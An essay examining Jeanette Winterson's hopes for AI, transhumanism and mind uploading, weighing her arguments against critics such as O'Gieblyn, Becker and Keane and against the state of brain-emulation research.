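In November 2023, a group of novelists and poets discussed the threats and possibilities of AI in the Guardian article *‘It is a beast that needs to be tamed’* (Evaristo, Winterson and colleagues, 2023). Winterson said that she wanted a transhuman and eventually a post-human future. This goes further than what she told Cripps because it is a wish about the whole species.

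But she thinks enhancement is pointless if people stay as they are now, which in her view is very violent and greedy. In *12 Bytes* she also calls them "intolerant, racist, sexist, patriarchal and generally vile". Ash, who interviewed her in March 2023 for *Jeanette Winterson wants more life*, read the book as an emphatic yes to the promise of more life, so long as people develop the technology with compassion. Ash thought such compassion less likely with every technical advance.

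Winterson explains the reasoning behind the condition most clearly in *The Future of Us*, an essay for the programme of a stage version of *The Matrix* that opened in Manchester in October 2023. She argues that "the dystopias we fear are amplifications of our own behaviour". Her examples are systems that were trained on biased records and repeated the bias when they were used to assess job applicants, screen benefit claims or identify people to the police as risks. Enhancement would presumably amplify our behaviour in the same way. A tyrant who lived for 1,000 years, with a mind a million times more powerful, would still be a tyrant, and his subjects could no longer expect to outlive him.

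This condition is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with her hopes for AI. In the same essay she asks how people who admire domination so much can teach machines to give it up. Then she says that because people are so bad at living together, "our best chance is to work with AI". If machines magnify their makers' faults, an AI made by violent and greedy people should be very unlikely to cure those faults. She would need some reason to think that it could learn compassion from people who have so little, or else a group of better people to teach it. She answers that "we can change the story because we are the story", which is encouraging, but she doesn't say who would change first.

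Part of her answer is to change who is in charge. She told Kara Swisher, in a podcast interview summarised by The New York Times, that rich and powerful men were driving innovation and that the public could not count on their "benevolence". In December 2023 she told The Irish Times that she was afraid of humans, not technology, and that a small group controlled AI and released only the information it wanted the public to have.

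By 2025 Winterson was describing the group as "a high priesthood of a few males", with everyone else reduced to passive consumers of what they make. Walsh, on stage with her, partly disagreed. He said that ChatGPT was not much of a secret and that he could build something like it himself if he had Sam Altman's billions. If he's right, lack of money keeps people out more than lack of knowledge does, and teaching the public how the machines work would do little to let more people in.

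Winterson had a better example of what the priests get to decide, which is how chatbots respond when they have no correct answer. They often give a false one when they could reply "I don't know". Researchers call this hallucination, but she prefers "machinesplaining", after the men who explain things to women rather than admit that they don't know. Walsh conceded that the companies had chosen to make their chatbots sound confident. That choice affects hundreds of millions of people, hardly any of whom had a say in it.

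### Telling the story backwards

Winterson made her most ambitious case for leaving the body in the same conversation, held on 21 May 2025 at Carriageworks in Sydney, according to UNSW Sydney's *The Art and Science of AI* (2025). Walsh had quoted the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of the Singularity, as saying that it contradicts our most deeply held notions of being. Winterson disagreed and explained why, according to UNSW Sydney's transcript.

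She began with her childhood church's teaching that the body is temporary. She said this life "was never meant to be it", so a believer would not be shocked to hear that people might one day live without their present bodies.

Next she turned to science, which in her account separated from religion at the Enlightenment. She argued that the same question can now be asked in both: "is consciousness obliged to materiality?" The religious answer, she said, has always been no, while the scientific answer was always yes, but "now science is saying, probably not". She had put the question this way since at least 2023, when she used almost the same words on the podcast Shelf Life.

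People in every age and culture have told stories about escaping death and the body. She then speculated that perhaps "we've been telling the story backwards". People may always have sensed that they would one day get free of death, but had no way of talking about it "except through a religious prism". Religion would then be an early description of what technology is going to do, whereas we usually suppose that technologists are copying religion's promises. The present might be "the moment where it becomes reality".

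Later in the conversation she added a psychological version. Every culture has had angels, demons, fairies and dead grandmothers, she said, so people already have practice living alongside beings without biological bodies. She asked whether we were "just getting ourselves ready over these millennia".

The step about science is the weakest. Scientists and philosophers disagree about whether a computer could be conscious, but those who think it could still expect consciousness to need something physical, even if it doesn't need flesh. When her church said that the soul would outlive the body, it didn't mean that the soul would move to a machine. Religion and science only seem to be converging because "materiality" can mean either being made of matter or being made of flesh.

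The stories also have a more ordinary explanation. People don't want to die, so they would tell stories about not dying whether or not anyone was ever going to achieve it. The same wish would lead engineers to work on the problem once they had the tools. People told stories about flying thousands of years before there were aeroplanes, but whoever first told the story of Icarus knew nothing about them. To prefer Winterson's account, we would need some idea of how ancient storytellers could have sensed what was coming, and she doesn't offer one.

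A weaker version of her idea is much easier to believe. Religious stories may have kept the wish alive and given people the confidence to act on it. O'Connell had reminded her in 2019 that the Russian Cosmists had transhumanist ideas more than a century ago. The first of them, Nikolai Fedorov, was a devout Orthodox Christian who believed that humanity had a duty to raise all its dead through science. For him the religious promise came first and the technical project followed from it, whereas Winterson tells the story in reverse.

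Winterson was surer of some of these claims than others. She stated as fact that religion had always treated the body as temporary, and that scientists were changing their minds. She said she "kind of" bought into Kurzweil's idea that merging with machines might be our evolutionary destiny. She said only that she did "genuinely wonder" about the backwards story, and she gave the best reason to doubt it, which was that her childhood might be so "hardwired" in her that she had pasted it on top of the present. She allowed that it might all be "an optimistic delusion", and agreed with Walsh that any upload would be a very partial version of the person. When he asked what would happen if this life was all there is, she said she could live with that, but only after "a damn good go in the other direction".

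"I'm not going to upload myself. I'm too old," Winterson said in Sydney, and she had told the Penguin podcast that there probably wouldn't be time. She was 65 that May. Kurzweil, who is eleven years older, still hopes to live long enough. Winterson said she didn't mind dying, because she was having a good life and wouldn't feel she had missed out. This is unusual for someone who wants to see the end of death, and it makes her hope easier to trust, since she doesn't expect to gain from it.

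### After Sydney

Her next book, *One Aladdin Two Lamps* (2025), mixes memoir and essays with retellings from the *One Thousand and One Nights*, in which Shahrazad puts off her execution by telling the king stories. Publishers Weekly's critic, reviewing it in 2025, thought its main concern was faith in story, and quoted Winterson calling phone addiction "a miserable way to live". Woodward's review, from March 2026, compares her to Shahrazad, talking to give everyone more time before the "tech bros" finish us off. Neither reviewer mentions uploading. They describe Winterson as crosser about technology than she was when Cripps met her, but mostly about social media, which she already hated in 2019.

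She sounded cooler about AI itself in Shanghai on 12 August 2026. Zhu (2026), in *珍妮特·温特森：如何谈论“爱”这件最难的事* (roughly, "how to talk about love, the hardest thing"), reports that she told the audience that AI only keeps copying the things we call books. She said that people care about the process, while AI cares about the product. Her example was her friend, the composer Max Richter, whom Google DeepMind had invited to play Beethoven. She said the company treated composing as a problem and wanted to know how to solve it faster, "and what we love is always the process". She also said she had unlimited faith in human imagination and curiosity.

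In Sydney fifteen months earlier, she had defended a short story written by an OpenAI model, saying it had structure and that she would have been happy to see it from a student. So she may have lost some of her interest in machines as writers, although she had also called ChatGPT "really banal" that evening in Sydney. The Shanghai event was about love, and Zhu records nothing from it about the body, uploading or the post-human future, so there is no sign that she has given up the wish she expressed in 2023. She did say that AI companies had paid her very well to use her books, and that she might spend the money on an AI girlfriend.

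## Where her critics disagree

### Does a religious resemblance count against a forecast?

Meghan O'Gieblyn, an American essayist, had a childhood much like Winterson's and also read the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but she came away less hopeful. Her parents were evangelicals who expected the Rapture, and she spent two years at a Bible college before she lost her faith. A friend then gave her Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and she became obsessed with transhumanism. In the 2021 WNYC Studios interview *Salvation Through Technology?*, she said it had offered "basically everything that a religious worldview had once offered me". She took years to notice the similarity, partly because most transhumanists called themselves atheists.

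O'Gieblyn now thinks the likeness is inherited. In *The Religious Foundations of Transhumanism* (2024), a podcast interview from The Nation, she traced the word "transhuman" to an Italian verb that Dante made up for passing beyond the human, which an English translator rendered as "transhuman" in 1814. In the 1940s the French priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin used the word for what people would become once technology had joined their minds together, which he expected to bring about the resurrection. The biologist Julian Huxley, a friend of Teilhard's, seems to have taken it from him and dropped the theology. Kurzweil compares the mind to a pattern in a river, which stays while the water changes. Origen of Alexandria, a third-century Christian theologian, used the same image to explain how a person could rise again after the body had rotted.

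After reading O'Gieblyn's essay, Kurzweil emailed her that people can only talk about transcendent things in metaphors, and that Christians used pre-modern ones while he used technological ones. O'Gieblyn took him to mean that he and the Christians were describing the same future. She began to wonder whether the prophets had foreseen the technology but lacked the words for it. This is very nearly Winterson's idea that we have been telling the story backwards, but O'Gieblyn mentions it as a sign that her research was making her "a little bit conspiratorial". Her considered view is that much of transhumanism is the same kind of wishful thinking that atheists used to find in believers.

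Adam Becker, an astrophysicist turned journalist, is more hostile. In *More Everything Forever* (2025) he describes a Silicon Valley ideology of technological salvation, which turns every problem into a technical one, suits the businesses that promote it, and promises an escape from all limits, including death. Besides drawing this parallel with religion, he also argues that the forecasts are bad science, and that exponential growth of the kind on Kurzweil's graph always exhausts some resource eventually. I think he is right to make both arguments, because the parallel with religion could explain why people like the forecasts, but only the scientific argument could show that they are wrong.

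The *Transhumanist FAQ*, most of which the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote, responds to the charge that transhumanism is a religion. It concedes that the movement may give people a sense of purpose, as religions do, but says that transhumanists expect no supernatural help. Instead, it says, they treat very long life and godlike intelligence as possible feats of engineering, to be judged by the evidence like any others. This answers the accusation that they believe in magic, but it doesn't answer O'Gieblyn, since people who reject the supernatural can still judge the evidence too leniently because they don't want to die.

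Scientists have been wrong before to distrust a theory because it sounded religious. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian priest and physicist, proposed that the universe began as a single, very dense atom. The astronomer Fred Hoyle, who coined the name "Big Bang", disliked the idea partly because it reminded him of Genesis. In the 1960s radio astronomers found radiation left over from the Big Bang, and Lemaître turned out to be right in outline.

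The age of a wish is also poor evidence that it will come true. Medieval alchemists wanted both an elixir of life and a way to turn lead into gold. Physicists can now make gold from lead in a particle accelerator, at great expense and in amounts far too small to see, but nobody has the elixir. Both wishes were old, so their age was no guide to which would come true.

Where a belief comes from does affect how far to trust the believer. Kurzweil keeps his dead father's letters, diaries and music in a storage unit, and O'Gieblyn says he has been open about his personal motive for predicting digital resurrection. If he would have predicted it whatever the evidence, his confidence gives us no extra reason to believe it, and we have only his graph to go on.

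Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI at the University of Zurich, doesn't see the resemblance to religion as an accusation. In *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, Brickell asked her what people miss when they dismiss religion while borrowing its language. She answered that they lose a chance to examine themselves, and anything useful that believers have learned from discussing the same questions for thousands of years. Winterson would surely agree. But Singler also says that new religious ideas always grow out of older ones, which explains the resemblance more simply than foresight does.

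### Can a mind leave its body?

Toby Walsh told Winterson in Sydney, "I'm very attached to my body," according to UNSW Sydney's transcript. He described a school of thought from the early days of AI, whose members believed that intelligence is a response to the complexity of the world and that only something situated in the world could have it. "There's no mind in a box," he said. Winterson said she believed that too, and that she thought an upload would be "very partial" because so much of what people understand depends on having a body. She later said that an AI can simulate emotion but can't feel it, because it has no limbic system, the part of the brain most involved in emotion.

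This was a large concession. Allington notes that when Winterson argues for separating mind and body in *12 Bytes*, she feels obliged to add "I mean this seriously". In Sydney, though, she called Descartes' separation of the two a "horror", because he had asked what he could know for certain and never thought of saying that he was loved. She can't easily hold both views. If bodies shape minds as much as she told Walsh, and she downloaded herself into a greyhound, her mind would soon become mostly like a greyhound's.

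She might not mind. When Walsh objected that people wouldn't live on in such an upload, she replied, "Well, something would, wouldn't it?"

It is unclear whether the simulation would be the same person, since the original could still be sitting in the chair after the scan. Mind Matters (2018) quotes the neuroscientist Michael Hendricks, who thinks the simulation would be somebody new. Destroying the brain during the scan would not settle the question, because it would only remove the person who could object.

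The case for uploading is stronger if the procedure is gradual. Suppose surgeons replace one neuron with an electronic part that does the same job, then another, and carry on for years. No single replacement seems enough to end the person's life, yet by the end the whole brain is electronic. The British philosopher Derek Parfit went further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that we care too much about whether a future person is really us. He thought what matters is how strongly that person's memories, intentions and character connect with ours. On his view, someone whose mind was only very partly uploaded would partly survive, which is roughly what Winterson claimed.

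Parfit's argument assumes that someone is there to have the memories. O'Gieblyn lost interest in uploading when she noticed that its promoters couldn't guarantee this. The program might talk exactly like her but experience nothing, and she saw no point in living for ever that way.

Nobody can settle any of this by experiment yet. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulating brains. They define an emulation as a model that behaves like the original because it reproduces the same internal causes, whereas a simulation need only produce the same behaviour.

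The test case for mind uploading is *C. elegans*, a transparent worm a millimetre long with about 300 neurons. Scientists published its wiring diagram in 1986 but still can't emulate the worm. The best recordings capture about half of its neurons at once, and less than a third when the worm is free to crawl, because movement makes recording harder. Davy Deng, one of six MIT brain researchers in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, concludes that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain.

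Fruit flies, which have about 140,000 neurons, have had more publicity. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) announced for the company Eon Systems that a virtual fly had "91% behavior accuracy". He listed the model's components as the wiring diagram, the strength of each connection estimated from its number of synapses, a map of which neurons excite or inhibit others, and a simple rule for when a neuron fires. The list includes no hormones and no means of learning. According to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, neuroscientists objected that the company had joined existing models of a fly's brain and body, apparently without the nerve cord that would connect them. Even Carboncopies, a foundation devoted to brain emulation, responded by asking for proper definitions and standards.

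The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to see the connections is about one cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 simulation of all 86 billion neurons by researchers at Fudan University, but they guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells. The simulation used 14,000 graphics processors and took ten hours to run five minutes of brain activity.

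Schons, a doctor who led the 2025 survey of the field, once found brain emulation absurd but has changed his mind. If emulating small brains works first, he thinks the first human emulation could come in the late 2040s, close to Kurzweil's 2045, and cost tens of billions of dollars. He allows that he could be off by 20 to 50 years. He expects the first emulations to be generic, because scientists will have to combine data from many brains, and he regards moving a particular person into a computer as much more speculative. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a shorter project, which would train a model of the human brain on data collected over five years, and reports that questions remain about whether it is feasible or useful.

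The MIT researchers disagree even about the aim. Ila Fiete thinks transferring consciousness could be possible. Caitlin Lienkaemper calls the project a "secular repackaging" of the immortal soul. Winterson describes uploading in similar terms, but Lienkaemper means it as a criticism. She says she is her body as much as her thoughts.

### Is she preaching?

Thomas-Corr wrote that when Winterson's scepticism fades, *12 Bytes* "reads like an evangelist sermon". Winterson does predict, without hedging, that the internet of things will start the "gradual dissolution of Homo sapiens as we know it" during the 2020s. Thomas-Corr also doubted that she meant it, since the book has so many examples of technology companies behaving badly.

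Her other complaint was that Winterson had made a factual error by confusing ordinary AI, which was fairly mundane and relied on machine learning and a lot of data, with AGI, which was decades away if it was possible at all. She argued that even the smartest computers could do only a few things well, and cited Janelle Shane, an optics researcher who writes about AI, for the view that AI's brainpower was closer to an earthworm's than a person's.

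This was reasonable to say in August 2021, but it has aged badly. By late 2026, a single general-purpose model can write software that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems that had gone unsolved for decades. Winterson pictured AGI as a machine that could make cheese on toast while chatting about the garden, and the chatting is now easy for AI.

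Making toast is harder for a machine, and Keane complains that Winterson never mentions the reason. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it is fairly easy to make computers reason like adults but very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Keane's complaint is a good criticism of a book about leaving the body behind. He was less accurate about machine reasoning. In October 2025 he dismissed as "plain nonsense" Sam Altman's claim that AI would soon discover new knowledge, but within about a year AI had done so in mathematics.

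So Winterson was closer to the truth about general AI than either of these critics, but not because she had better evidence. Allington thinks her optimism is largely a choice, and she more or less agrees. In Sydney she joked that it was a mental illness, then said that she could never have got through her own life without it. She also said "I don't know" much more often than preachers usually do, so the charge of preaching fits parts of the book better than it fits her.

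Progress in language models doesn't show that mind uploading will work. Schons compares the models to aeroplanes, which fly without copying a bird's feathers or muscles. Engineers trained them on huge amounts of text and other data, without scanning anyone's brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues give a good example of the difference. A language model trained on your diary may write just as you do and express your opinions, but if you ask about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. A true emulation would remember the event or say that it couldn't. The chatbot that Kurzweil made from his father's writings is like the diary model, however much it sounds like his father. AI surpassed the abilities of an earthworm some time ago, but brain emulation still can't reproduce a much simpler worm.

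AI could still help them indirectly. Google's PATHFINDER, a program that traces neurons through stacks of images, cuts human checking by a factor of about 80. Schons doubts the whole project will speed up by as much, because a large part of it is preparing and imaging real tissue, and better software can't make the chemistry go much faster.

### Who would benefit?

Keane mainly objects that Winterson says surprisingly little about who decides which people gain from AI, and hardly mentions democracy. He imagines an economy in which 0.1 per cent of people own the machines, another 0.9 per cent administer everyone else, and the remaining 99 per cent scramble for what is left. He particularly dislikes her remark that "the evil is in our hearts", because it blames human nature for things that particular companies and governments are doing.

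This is unfair to much of the book. Allington, who says Winterson is no cheerleader for Big Tech, quotes what she wrote about Amazon, Google and Facebook: "This isn't wealth creation; it is wealth extraction." Keane himself takes some of his evidence from her, including the claim that Meta spends only 1 per cent of its revenue on wages. She was just as angry in Sydney, five months before his lecture. In the Industrial Revolution, she said, an owner whose new machine did the work of eight men would sack seven, halve the eighth man's pay, and then wonder why people wanted to smash the machine. When Walsh called the weekend a gift of that revolution, she said workers had had to fight for it.

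Keane is more convincing when he says that she is vague about remedies. She writes that "accountability matters" without explaining who would hold the companies to account, or how. She jokingly told the Sydney audience to go to Walsh's office and bother him, but her serious suggestions, a basic income and a fairer society, were not much more detailed. Walsh thought people would have to organise and demand a share, as they had before. Keane would add taxes on automated machines, shorter working hours and lawsuits, such as the one in which authors won at least $1.5 billion from the AI company Anthropic, about $3,000 a book.

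The question of who benefits is most pressing for uploading. Schons roughly estimates that mapping the first human brain would cost $100 billion, and each one after that tens of billions. The cost may well fall, since it has already dropped from about $16,500 per neuron in the first worm to about $100 in recent work on small animals. But it would have to reach one cent per neuron before mapping one person's brain cost as little as a billion dollars. Keane points out that a third of the world's people have never been online.
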